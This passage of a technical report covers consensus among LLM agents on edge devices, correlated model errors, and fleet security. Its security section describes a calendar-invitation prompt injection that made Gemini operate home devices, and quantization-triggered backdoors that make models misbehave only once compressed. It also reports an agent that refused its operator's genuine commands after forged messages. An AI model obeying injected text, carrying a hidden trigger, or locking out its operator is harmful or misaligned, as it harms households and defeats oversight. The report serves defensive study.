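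*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of teamwork problems. In one, agents had to agree on 0 or 1 but could message only their neighbours. In groups of up to 16, the ten models tested succeeded in between 67 and 100 percent of cases. Assigning roles so that no two neighbours had the same one was harder, and the best model managed it in 62 percent of cases. With 100 agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only model tested at that size, solved almost none of the problems. Some groups settled on a strategy too late to carry it out. Agents also tended to accept what their neighbours told them, including mistakes.

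### Dropping the extremes before the model sees them

In Anand and Pappas's experiment, fifteen honest agents had to end up with the same number from 0 to 50, while a growing number of Byzantine agents tried to pull some of them high and others low. The agents ran Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter model that would fit on a home hub. The model chose each agent's number, but first a fixed rule sorted the numbers the agent received and removed the *B* lowest and the *B* highest.

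Suppose seven agents, two of them Byzantine, propose

0, 23, 24, 25, 25, 26, 50

The filter drops the two lowest numbers, 0 and 23, and the two highest, 26 and 50, which leaves 24, 25 and 25. Honest agents proposed two of the dropped numbers, but the remaining ones are almost the same, so the model has little left to decide. If both liars had proposed 50, the average of all seven numbers would have been about 32, while the filter would have left 25, 25 and 26.

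Every surviving number must fall within the range of the honest ones. If a survivor were higher than every honest number, the two higher numbers that the filter dropped would be too, which would require three liars.

Without the filter, agreement became rarer with each added Byzantine agent. In one set of trials, groups of 21 with six Byzantine agents never agreed in 10, 20 or 30 rounds, although the theorem allows groups of this makeup to succeed. With the filter, agreement rose to about 100 percent over 30 trials per setting. The operator doesn't need to know the exact number of Byzantine agents. When Anand and Pappas set the filter to drop the six highest and six lowest numbers, all the groups agreed, whether they had zero, two or four Byzantine agents. Without the filter, only 60 percent of groups with no Byzantine agents had agreed, so the filter seems to help mainly by leaving the model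 fewer options. These last tests had only ten trials per setting.

The Byzantine agents were also easy to beat. They pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter cuts, because they hadn't been told about the filter. A cleverer agent could propose numbers inside the honest range and keep the group from settling. The filter continued to work beyond the 3*B* + 1 limit because the theorem assumes the worst possible adversary, and these agents were much weaker. On a different network, where agents could message only some of the others, the filter added little because the unfiltered groups already did well.

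Both experiments used small, older models in simulated networks that lost no messages, and both asked for a single integer. If a fleet needs to agree on a number such as a charging limit, each device's model could propose a value, and ordinary code could filter and average the proposals instead of a language model. This would be similar to Du and Chan's design.

### Agreeing on plans and answers

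A filter that sorts numbers can't sort sentences, so *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts the idea to written answers that someone can check. Each agent judges how much to trust the messages it receives, discards the least reliable, and uses the rest to refine its own answer.

In many systems, one agent acts as leader and proposes an answer for the others to approve. A Byzantine (faulty or malicious) leader can waste a whole round, and the group can approve a mediocre answer without considering a better one. DecentLLMs, the system described in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025), has no leader. Several worker agents answer the question independently, and evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual errors and faulty logic. The system combines the scores for each answer and picks the answer with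 the highest result.

It combines the evaluators' score lists with the geometric median, the point whose total distance to all the lists is smallest. With only one criterion, this is the ordinary median. If five evaluators give an answer 16, 17, 18, 0 and 0, the average is about 10 but the median is 16, so two dishonest evaluators can't give a good answer a low score.

The workers were models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. DecentLLMs chose the right answer to 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, compared with 64 and 50 for two methods of voting on a leader's proposal. Jo did not run those two methods and instead assumed which answer a leader would get accepted. In a test on one question, the system chose a correct answer with eight honest evaluators and six Byzantine ones. It failed with seven Byzantine ones, although the honest evaluators still outnumbered them. The Byzantine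 answers were crude, with inserted advertisements and altered numbers.

The evaluators were mostly large models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is the main obstacle to using the scheme on a fleet of small devices. Combining their scores took about 221 seconds, however many agents were Byzantine. Even these evaluators ranked some wrong answers above right ones. A satellite fleet could use the scheme when it has a link to the ground, but then a single large model might answer the question itself.

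### Newer models, competing interests and real questions

In a more recent experiment, *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) had 36 agents with conflicting incentives choose red or blue. Half would earn £0.20 if everyone chose red and £0.15 if everyone chose blue, and the other half had the reverse payoffs. If they didn't all agree within 50 rounds, nobody earned anything. Devices with different owners can face a similar conflict, for example when a neighbourhood's batteries have to settle on a charging schedule that suits some households better than others.

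Six open models with 3 billion or more parameters reached consensus in 165 of 2,160 games, or 7.6 percent. People succeeded in 18 to 95 percent of comparable games, depending on the conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol, a large hosted model from OpenAI, succeeded in 129 of 180 games, or 72 percent. It switched from its preferred colour more readily and followed the majority of its neighbours more closely.

Success depended on how the agents were connected and what they could communicate, as well as on model size. When every message reached the entire network, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters matched or outperformed human players. GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger model, succeeded in 86 percent of its other games but failed in every game in which the agents formed nine tight groups of four and could see their neighbours' colours but not exchange messages. Satellites that communicate mostly within their own orbital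 plane form clusters of this kind. The open models in this experiment dated from 2024, so the results don't show how well current small models would do.

On real questions, agents can improve their answers by reading each other's reasoning, which makes it harder to know when they have agreed. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents that answer a problem with 17, 17 and 13. After they exchange their reasoning, one of the agents that answered 17 finds its error and switches to 13, the correct answer, which now has the majority. A system that stopped at the first majority would have kept 17.

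Smaller models revised their answers most. On 100 general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1-8B revised 64 answers after an exchange, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 79 percent. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, revised one. Ruan and colleagues built a system called Aegean that accepts an answer only after enough agents have held it for several rounds. Once enough agents agree, it stops waiting for the slow ones. On hard maths problems, the slowest of three models took an average of 371 seconds per round, and the fastest took 6. Aegean was 1.2 to 20 times as fast as systems that wait for every agent, and its accuracy stayed within 2.5 percent of theirs. It assumes that a faulty agent stops responding and never sends false information.

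These tests come closer to useful work, but they don't resemble a working fleet because none of the experiments used small devices that lose contact with one another. Jo put each worker on its own machine, but each was a workstation with 256 GB of memory and a graphics card.

### Groups that agree on something false

The readiness to revise that helped Llama 3.1-8B can also lead a group to a wrong answer. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters revise their estimates. Each model gave the probability that a claim was true, read another agent's opinion, and gave a new probability. The claims included popular myths, such as goldfish having a three-second memory.

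Classical theories of consensus assume that agents average their opinions. An agent that is 40 percent confident in a claim and hears from one that is 60 percent confident should end up somewhere in between. Over 73,080 exchanges, the models often moved past the other agent's opinion or away from it instead. The average opinion also drifted. If each round of exchanges raises the average by one percentage point, a population that starts at 20 percent reaches certainty after 80 rounds, whether or not the claim is true.

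Dhayalkar used the measured behaviour to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. For four of the eight models, the population became confident that false claims were true. The model's own drift and the wording of the messages affected the outcome, but which agents could talk to each other made almost no difference.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about networks. In its simulations, agents had to settle on one of two words as a shared convention. Denser networks usually agreed faster, and in a few cases the shape of the network determined which word won, or whether either did. An attacker could do the most damage by taking over the best-connected agents. The two results are compatible if the pull towards one answer is strong for factual claims and weak for arbitrary words. Whether a picture shows smoke is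 a factual question, but the choice between two equally good orbits is arbitrary, like the choice of word.

For such questions, an operator should have each device record its answer before reading the others'. Discussion can still improve the final answer, as it did for Ruan and colleagues, and the operator can check the record to see how many devices reached that answer on their own.

### How much evidence is a majority?

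Even answers that devices reach separately may share a cause. Suppose three devices each misjudge 10 percent of images. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three devices each err on 10 percent of images, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8 percent of cases. If they always err on the same images, the majority is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and using three devices is no more accurate than using one.

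Let *r* be the correlation between devices' errors, which is 0 if an error on one device makes an error on another no more or less likely, and 1 if the devices always err together. Most fleets will fall somewhere in between. For example, *r* = 0.3 can be pictured simply as all devices getting the same result, right or wrong, in 30 percent of cases and erring independently in the rest.

| Correlation of errors | Wrong majority, 3 devices | Wrong majority, 9 devices |
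|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0.09% |
| 0.3 | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

If the devices' errors are independent, going from three devices to nine makes a wrong majority about thirty times less likely. With a correlation of 0.3 between errors, the same increase cuts the risk by less than half, and in this model the risk never falls below 3 percent, however many devices are added.

Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of independent votes:

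effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the effective number of votes from the variance of their average. The average of *n* independent votes has a variance of *v*/*n*, where *v* is the variance of one vote. A correlation of *r* between votes gives each pair a covariance of *rv*, which raises the variance of the average to *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The effective number is the number of independent votes whose average would have that same variance.

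A hundred copies of a model at *r* = 0.3 count as 100 ÷ 30.7, or about 3.3 independent votes. A million copies would count for little more, because the effective number of votes cannot exceed 1/*r*. The formula measures how much information the votes carry, but does not by itself predict how often the majority will be right.

### What researchers have measured

Different language models make the same mistakes far more often than chance would suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models were more likely to share errors if they came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were more accurate.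 *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed legal questions chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

Several groups have calculated effective votes for panels of models that judge text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. Their main panel was five small open models with two prompts each, and they also tested large hosted models.

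| Panel | Votes cast | Correlation of errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations of model and prompt | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six large and five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

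In Kohli's test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. Unanimous answers were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for nine independent voters of the same quality. The panel scored 72.0 percent, and its best member alone scored 71.8 percent.

Voting can even be less accurate than using the best single model. On the Colombian legal questions, the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer, but a vote can't identify which one.

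Weighting the votes more cleverly helps little. Kohli found that established methods recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. Confidence is also an unreliable guide. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models tended to be highly confident in the wrong answers they shared, although the comparison covered few questions and was not statistically significant. If the same holds for small models, systems that weight votes by confidence, like Dahshan and colleagues' gateway, would give those shared wrong answers more weight.

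These figures come from written questions, so they are only a rough guide to a fleet of cameras and sensors. Two copies of a model that receive the same image and always pick the most likely answer have a correlation of 1. Four satellites that photograph the same hillside from different angles, minutes apart, should do better, because glare or cloud may mislead one but not the others. But if the model has never learned to tell smoke from mist, all four will probably fail together. Devices can also share a bad input, such as a wrong weather forecast.

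### Do different models help?

Mixing models from different families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation of errors was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. At those correlations, mixing families raises the number of effective votes from 1.5 to 1.8 for three devices, and raises the ceiling for a very large fleet from 1.9 to 2.9.

Hossain and colleagues found a larger benefit from mixing large and small models. A large model and a small one had an average error correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to six large ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. More independent votes did not always mean better decisions. On one benchmark, the mixed panel was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three large models from different companies. On another, the mixed panel scored 71.3 percent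 and the three large models 68.0. The finding applies to a hub or satellite that can consult a large hosted model, but not to a fleet that is out of contact and has only its small models. It also gives some support to cloud fallback as a check on local answers.

Using models from different companies does not reliably make their votes independent. Kohli's seven model families produced only two effective votes. In one of Hossain and colleagues' datasets, small models from different families shared more errors than a single model did across different prompts, while in another they shared fewer. Large models from different companies were about as correlated with each other as Google's Gemini models were.

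Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose measuring the difference between models directly. They collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and compressed each pair of models' answers together, as in a zip file. Texts with similar patterns compress better together. The pairs whose texts were least similar, after a correction for the characters used, shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the most similar pairs. An operator could use this measure to shortlist models without labelled test data. However, the relationship was modest, and they tested the models on benchmark questions, without tools or sensors.

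Mixing models also has drawbacks. Three models on three types of device mean nine combinations to test instead of three, and the tests must be repeated after every update. Prompts that work well with one model may fail with another. Two clearly weaker models can outvote the best one. For a household with a few devices, a single well-tested model is probably the better choice. A fleet of thousands has more to gain from mixing models, because a weakness shared by every device would affect the whole fleet at once.

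Before adding a second model, an operator can measure how much its errors overlap with those of the first. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples, which for a satellite could be a few hundred images that people have already labelled. In the earlier oil-spill example, one model reported about nine of ten spills and raised about 100 false alarms among 10,000 images a day. Suppose a second model is equally good, and the satellite reports a spill only if both agree.

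| Correlation of the two models' errors | False alarms per day | Spills reported, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.7 |
| 0.3 | 31 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 8.8 |

The second model removes 99 percent of the false alarms if its errors are independent of the first model's, and about 69 percent if the errors have a correlation of 0.3. In both cases the satellite misses more spills than it would with one model. A different kind of instrument may be a better check than a second model. Radar does not depend on sunlight, so it is less likely to fail on the same scenes as a camera. In a house, an ordinary smoke alarm can check a camera with a vision-language model at a fraction of the cost of a second model.

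## How does spreading agents over many devices change the security risks?

If every device in a fleet shares a weakness, attackers can find it on one device and use it on the rest. But spreading agents out can also limit the damage from a break-in. A company that runs a million households' agents in one data centre holds video and door codes from all of them, and one break-in could expose everything. If each household runs its own agent, breaking into one hub yields only that household's data. However, there are then a million hubs to defend, mostly in homes where nobody watches for intrusions, and anyone can buy one and take it apart.

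The damage from a break-in depends on what else it opens. Suppose an attacker has a chance *q* of getting into any one device within a year, independently of the others. The chance of getting into at least one of *n* devices is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each of 100 devices has an independent 1 percent chance of being broken into, there is a 63 percent chance that an attacker gets into at least one. If every device has its own key, the attacker gains control of one device on average. If all the devices share a key, the first break-in opens the whole fleet, and the average rises to 63. A central server with a 5 percent chance of a break-in would lose the equivalent of 5 devices on average. By this measure, the fleet is much safer than the server if its devices have separate keys, but much less safe if they share one.

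These chances are invented, and devices that run the same software are not really independent. But stolen credentials are a common way in. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a survey by the security company Thales in which 67 percent of organisations that had suffered cloud attacks named credential theft as a way into the systems that manage their cloud services.

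### The Imperial College test house

Zhan and colleagues, most of them at Imperial College London, took the most detailed measurements, in a home they equipped with three agents. A Mac mini ran the message broker and the agent that directed the other two. A phone ran a mobile agent, and a small Intel computer passed commands to Home Assistant, a popular home-automation program. Home Assistant controlled five lamps, three switches, a camera, two motion sensors, a speaker and a microphone. Every command and log entry went through the single broker, on a private encrypted network unreachable from the public internet.

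Zhan and colleagues timed 150 commands to a lamp, from the agent's message to confirmation that the lamp had changed.

| Stage | Mean time |
|---|---|
| The agent sends the command to the broker | 36.4 ms |
| Home Assistant reads the lamp's present state | 28.6 ms |
| Home Assistant switches the lamp | 27.6 ms |
| Home Assistant confirms the new state | 24.1 ms |
| Total | 116.7 ms |

They estimate that a door lock takes about 500 ms to move, so a program that watches the broker might stop a bad command halfway, though nobody tried this on a real lock. By the figures above, an order to stop would take another 93 ms to reach the lock and act, which leaves about 290 ms to recognise the problem. A fixed rule can easily do that in time, but a language model or a person usually can't.

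The watching program would also have to know which commands are bad. Zhan and colleagues sent the broker a command with no sender, a command with a false sender, a copy of an earlier command, and a command sent straight to a safety-critical channel, bypassing any agent's logic. The broker accepted all four. All 100 commands they audited in normal operation carried a complete record of who sent what and when. But each sender fills in its own name, so even a complete log is weak evidence of who sent a command once one device is compromised.

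This also undermines the voting schemes in the previous section. The 3*B* + 1 limit assumes that receivers know who sent each message. On this broker, one hijacked agent can pose as all the others, and adding honest agents doesn't help. An attacker would first need to get onto the private network, for example by stealing a device or slipping a malicious add-on into an agent's software.

When the phone lost its Wi-Fi, it was unreachable for 35.7 seconds. Its network software spent nearly all of that time finding another route, and reconnecting to the broker took about 9 ms. The outage was probably longer than usual, because the phone switched to a cable connection meant for software developers instead of a mobile network. If an agent unlocked a door just before an outage, it would leave no record of doing so until the connection returned, and an attacker who can interrupt the network can choose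 when the outage happens.

The phone's silent switch to a cloud model left no trace on the broker either. Anyone able to overload the local model could trigger that switch deliberately.

The finding that "zero" data left the house covers only messages between devices, not the agents' reasoning in the cloud. The comparison with ten cloud calls involved unequal workloads, and Zhan and colleagues call it only a rough guide.

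### Two failures that nobody planned

The agents had no common store of files, so they copied the text of documents into their messages, and each agent edited its own copy. Within minutes the copies differed. One agent took part in an experiment through the broker, but its chat session with the operator had no record of it. The team then added a shared store with version control, which records the author of each change and makes conflicts visible. Later they added an agent to the house to keep this record. It had no other job and could not command devices.

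The other failure followed from the forgery tests. After a series of obviously false messages, the directing agent began to treat everything on the broker as hostile and refused genuine commands from its operator. It cooperated again only after a person confirmed the commands through Telegram, a separate chat service. The agent's caution was reasonable, since it could not tell real messages from forged ones. But it gives an attacker an easy way to lock an owner out, because the forged messages work even when the agent recognizes them as false. Conventional software would have obeyed the forgeries or rejected them by a rule, and either way it would have kept accepting the operator's commands.

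Zhan and colleagues observed each failure once, in one house, and tested no defences. They also did not study hidden instructions or tampered models. They conclude that the arrangement of a system matters more for its security than safeguards in the model or the prompt. This is plausible for forged messages, but they did not measure any such safeguards.

### One credential for 7,000 vacuums

In early 2026, a software engineer named Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. His program sent DJI's servers the token that proved he owned his robot, and the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries as well, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. He could have watched their cameras, listened through their microphones and read the floor plans of strangers' homes, but he reported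 the flaw instead.

*A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs*, a notice from Azerbaijan's computer security authority, attributes the access to a misconfigured server. The robots themselves worked as designed, but the server, in effect, checked that a credential was genuine without checking which robot it belonged to. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* calls this a "backend validation issue", which the company had already found in its own review in late January. DJI reports no evidence that customers' data was misused. The same flaw affected some of its power stations (large portable batteries).

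The Romo holds three security certifications, but a buyer can evidently learn little from them about the server behind the device. But the central server also made the flaw easy to fix. DJI applied its fixes on 8 and 10 February, and owners did not have to do anything. If the same flaw had been in the software of 7,000 independent robots, each would have needed an update, and some would have been switched off or out of reach.

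No language model controlled the vacuums, as far as anyone has reported. If an agent had controlled them, an intruder could also have exploited its memories, its permissions and its model's ability to carry out general requests.

### Captured hardware

A thief can spend weeks extracting the secrets from a stolen hub, which is more useful if those secrets also work on other devices. In *IoT Goes Nuclear* (2017), Ronen, Shamir and colleagues used equipment that cost a few hundred dollars to recover the key that Philips used to protect software updates for its Hue lamps. Because the lamps shared this key, an attacker could buy one lamp and use it to prepare an update that others would accept. Combined with another flaw, this could have let malicious software spread from lamp to lamp across a city. Philips fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

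A model stored on a device is easier to copy than a cryptographic key. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2021) examined 1,468 phone apps with built-in machine learning and found that 41 percent left their models unprotected. The researchers could also extract models from two thirds of the rest. Encrypting a model file protects it only until the model runs, because the model must then be readable in memory.

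Many fleets run public models such as Gemma and Qwen, so a thief gains nothing by stealing a copy. Theft is a greater risk when the operator has retrained the model, because an attacker with a copy can privately test thousands of altered images until one misleads it. The same image would probably mislead the whole fleet.

Satellites are the exception, because almost nobody can reach one. Their ground stations and customers' terminals have no such protection.

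### Instructions hidden in what a device reads

A language model receives its instructions and its data as the same kind of text, so words in an email, a web page or a picture can act as commands. Researchers call this prompt injection. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated it in a real flat with Google's Gemini assistant. They sent the owner a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. When the owner later asked Gemini about the day's appointments, Gemini operated lights, shutters and a boiler. Google added defences after the researchers reported the problem.

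Gemini is a large hosted model with a security team. A small model on a home hub may be easier to fool, particularly if compression has weakened its safety training. The hub also takes in text from many places, such as a parcel label in front of its camera, the name of a nearby device or a message from another agent. Messages between agents need particular care. The survey *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) warns that the output of one compromised model can reach the next as a malicious input. In the Imperial house, such a message could come from a genuine agent and carry its correct name.

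An attacker is more likely to manipulate a satellite's agent through its prompts than through its camera images, which contain few readable words. Operators change the YAM-9 satellite's task by uploading new text, so these uploads need the same protection as software updates.

### Backdoors that appear after quantization

Most operators download a model that somebody else has made. Anyone who tests it first usually does so at full precision, but the fleet then runs a quantized version. In the earlier worked example, quantization changed the weight 0.12 to 0.10, as it would any weight between 0.075 and 0.125. Many different full-precision models therefore become exactly the same 4-bit model, and an attacker can publish one that behaves well at full precision but becomes harmful when quantized.

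*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed this for nine formats used by llama.cpp, including the popular Q4_K_M. The table gives the paper's results for manipulated versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

| Behaviour | Original model, full precision | Manipulated, full precision | Manipulated, Q4_K_M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code free of detected security flaws | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
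| Answers that mention a chosen brand | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

At full precision, the manipulated model wrote safer code than the original, so a careful tester might well have preferred it. Kadadekar and Kaya found that the Q4_K_M format changed refusals very little, but they studied accidental damage, and the format does not protect against an attacker who plans for it.

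*AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) extends the problem to agents. A person can ignore a strange answer, but software carries out a tool call at once. The paper tested six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, about the size a hub can run. At full precision, none misbehaved on the trigger phrases. After quantization, they made the attacker's chosen call in 76 to 100 percent of cases. These figures use the format most favourable to the attacker for each model and task, so they are closer to a ceiling than an average. The attacker also has to guess the name of a tool that the victim's agent will have.

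*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the harmful behaviour can look like an ordinary weakness of a small model, so an operator who expects a 4-bit model to make mistakes may not investigate. All these cases are laboratory demonstrations with models that the researchers altered.

Operators need to test the quantized file anyway, but a test rarely finds a trigger phrase that the tester doesn't know. They can also disrupt the rounding that the attacker relies on. Egashira and colleagues restored normal behaviour by adding small random changes to the weights before quantization, but the right amount for one model was ten times that for another.

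*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) avoids that tuning. It runs ordinary prompts through the quantized model, finds the main ways its layers differ from the full-precision ones, and adds a small correction. On a model with three billion parameters, three kinds of attack had made the quantized version comply with 82 to 88 percent of harmful requests. The correction reduced that to 0 to 5 percent. It takes about 3.2 percent more memory, or 64 MB for a 2 GB model. However, computing the correction requires the full-precision original, which a household that downloaded a ready-made 4-bit file doesn't have.

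### Satellites and the equipment below them

On 24 February 2022, around the time Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network that serves Europe. According to Viasat, the network's operator, the attackers broke into the system used to manage the modems and sent legitimate management commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory. The satellite kept working, but Viasat had to supply almost 30,000 replacement modems. In Germany, about 5,800 wind turbines lost their connection to the company that monitored them but continued generating electricity under their own automatic control.

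Like the Romo case, the attack went through the operator's own management system, and the devices carried out its commands. Requiring valid signatures would not have stopped those commands if the management system could sign them, but limiting how many modems one command could change in an hour would have. The turbines are an encouraging example of the layered design that Rüb and Gerhards propose, because the lower layers kept working after the upper ones were lost.

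The satellites may not be much better defended. In *Space Odyssey*, Willbold and colleagues (2023) examined the onboard software of three real satellites and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. The software often didn't properly check who was allowed to send commands. They also surveyed 19 satellite developers and concluded that the industry had long relied on secrecy for protection. The sample of three satellites was small and included research craft. Still, an attacker who controls a satellite's command link doesn't need to fool the onboard model, so an operator should probably secure the link before worrying about adversarial images.

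### What captured devices do together

Criminal fleets of small devices are already far larger than any legitimate fleet of agents. These fleets, called botnets, are made up of hijacked devices that follow one attacker's commands, usually to flood a website or network with more traffic than it can handle. In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany seized infrastructure behind four botnets. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the four had taken over more than three million devices, and SecurityWeek's *Aisuru and Kimwolf DDoS Botnets Disrupted in International Operation* lists video recorders, cameras and Wi-Fi routers among them.

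Aisuru, the largest of four botnets that authorities disrupted, had issued more than 200,000 attack commands, according to Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026). An attack in November 2025 reached 31.4 terabits per second, nearly six times the biggest of 2024. It lasted 35 seconds, and the botnet behind it included more than two million Android devices, mostly cheap televisions, according to The Hacker News' *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2026). If two million devices took part, each had to send only about 16 megabits per second on average, which many home connections can support.

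Two of the four botnets specialised in devices that were not directly exposed to the internet. This is a risk for a house like Imperial's, because its broker trusts everything on its private network, and a hijacked television on that network could be enough to begin an attack.

The arrests and seizures helped only partly. Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, reports that law enforcement has had some effect but that attacks have become more intense. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026) puts the total for a single quarter at more than half of the 34.4 million such attacks in all of 2025. The 31.4 terabit record may also have been broken. Antipov (2026), in *Терабит в секунду — это уже норма*, reports over 930 very large attacks in half a year and cites a new Cloudflare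 account of the largest attack ever.

Attackers benefit from distribution for the same reasons as other users. TechRadar's *Hackers can now launch massive 2Tbps attacks* describes a botnet that reads its orders from a public blockchain, so police have no central server to seize. Qrator Labs, a security company cited in the article, reports that the largest botnet it tracks grew from 1.33 million to 13.5 million devices in about a year. That figure is uncertain because botnet sizes are hard to measure and Qrator sells protection against botnet attacks.

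None of these botnets needed AI on the devices. The report later discusses whether attackers could use a hijacked fleet to run or spread an AI model.

### Attacks on the grid through household demand

Heaters, air conditioners, car chargers and home batteries use much more electricity than televisions, so a botnet of them could strain the power grid as well as send traffic. In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated an attacker switching on many such devices at once. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak, raising demand by 1 percent overloaded some lines, which shut down and pushed their load onto others. In total, 263 lines failed and 86 percent of demand went unmet. The attack would have required about 210,000 air conditioners drawing 1 kW each, or 42,000 home batteries charging at 5 kW each.

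The next year, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick replied with *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019). They simulated a large North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points, and paid closer attention to the equipment that protects it. For instance, when demand exceeds supply, this equipment automatically disconnects some customers so that the rest keep their power. They also assumed stronger attackers than the earlier study had. The attacks could split the grid into separate parts and leave some customers without electricity, but the protections prevented a total blackout in the wide range of cases they tried.

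The disagreement is mostly about how realistic the models are, and the reply's case is stronger. But it doesn't settle the matter for every grid, because grids differ in how close to their limits they run and both studies are simulations. The total power an attacker controls matters more than the number of devices. Operators in continental Europe plan for the sudden loss of 3,000 MW of generation, and 600,000 batteries switching on together at 5 kW each would have about the same effect. Two million 100-watt televisions would add at most 200 MW, if all of them had been off.

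A battery's fixed logic can greatly weaken such an attack by applying the random delay from the earlier example to any large change in power, whoever orders it. Demand then climbs more slowly, which gives grid operators time to respond. The delay would slow the battery's helpful responses too, so the logic should exempt responses to changes in grid frequency that the battery has measured itself. An attacker who replaces the fixed logic can still remove the delay.

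### Defences and what they cost on weak hardware

Zhan and colleagues say their house lacks signed messages, protection against replayed messages, limits on what each agent may send, and a clear policy for cloud fallback. All of these techniques are decades old. Liu and colleagues recommend a stricter approach, called zero trust, in which the system checks every message and gives each agent only the access its task requires. They also recommend constant monitoring, which is hard on a device that is out of contact, since at the 805 bytes of messages per action that Zhan and colleagues measured, a log of about 650 actions would fill a typical microcontroller's memory.

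An authentication code proves who sent a message using fewer resources than any other method. The sender and receiver share a secret key, and the sender computes a short code from the key and the message. Changing either produces a different code. A full code is 32 bytes, about 4 percent of those 805, and a microcontroller can compute it in well under a millisecond.

Some radio messages are too small even for that. LoRa, a long-range radio for battery-powered sensors, allows 51 bytes of data per message at its slowest European setting. Its usual network protocol therefore authenticates each message with a code of only 4 bytes. There are about 4.3 billion possible codes, so a random guess will almost never be right.

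Shared keys have a weakness, which is that anyone who can check a code can also forge one. If a whole fleet has one key, a single stolen lamp can imitate the operator. Giving every pair of devices its own key avoids this but takes

*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

keys, or almost 50 million for 10,000 devices. The broker could instead share one key with each device and check every message itself. That needs only 10,000 keys, but the broker then holds all of them, and the fleet is back to having one machine that can open everything.

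Digital signatures solve this with a pair of keys. The private key stays on the sender's device and signs messages, while the public key can only check signatures. An operator can then broadcast one signed command to the whole fleet without giving any receiver the means to forge the next. A typical signature is 64 bytes, too long for that LoRa message. Checking it takes roughly a million processor steps, or about 10 ms on a 100 MHz microcontroller, which is acceptable for a lock but too slow for a fast control loop. Storing 10,000 public keys of 32 bytes each would use 320 KB, more than half of a microcontroller's memory, so a small device should keep only the public keys of the operator and a few neighbours.

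A valid signature doesn't show that a message is new, so an attacker can resend a signed command. Numbering commands lets a device ignore both accidental and deliberate repeats, but the device has to remember the last number through a power cut, and the flash memory that stores it wears out with repeated writing. Saving only every hundredth number, and skipping ahead by a hundred after a restart, makes the memory last much longer, but the sender then has to skip ahead too.

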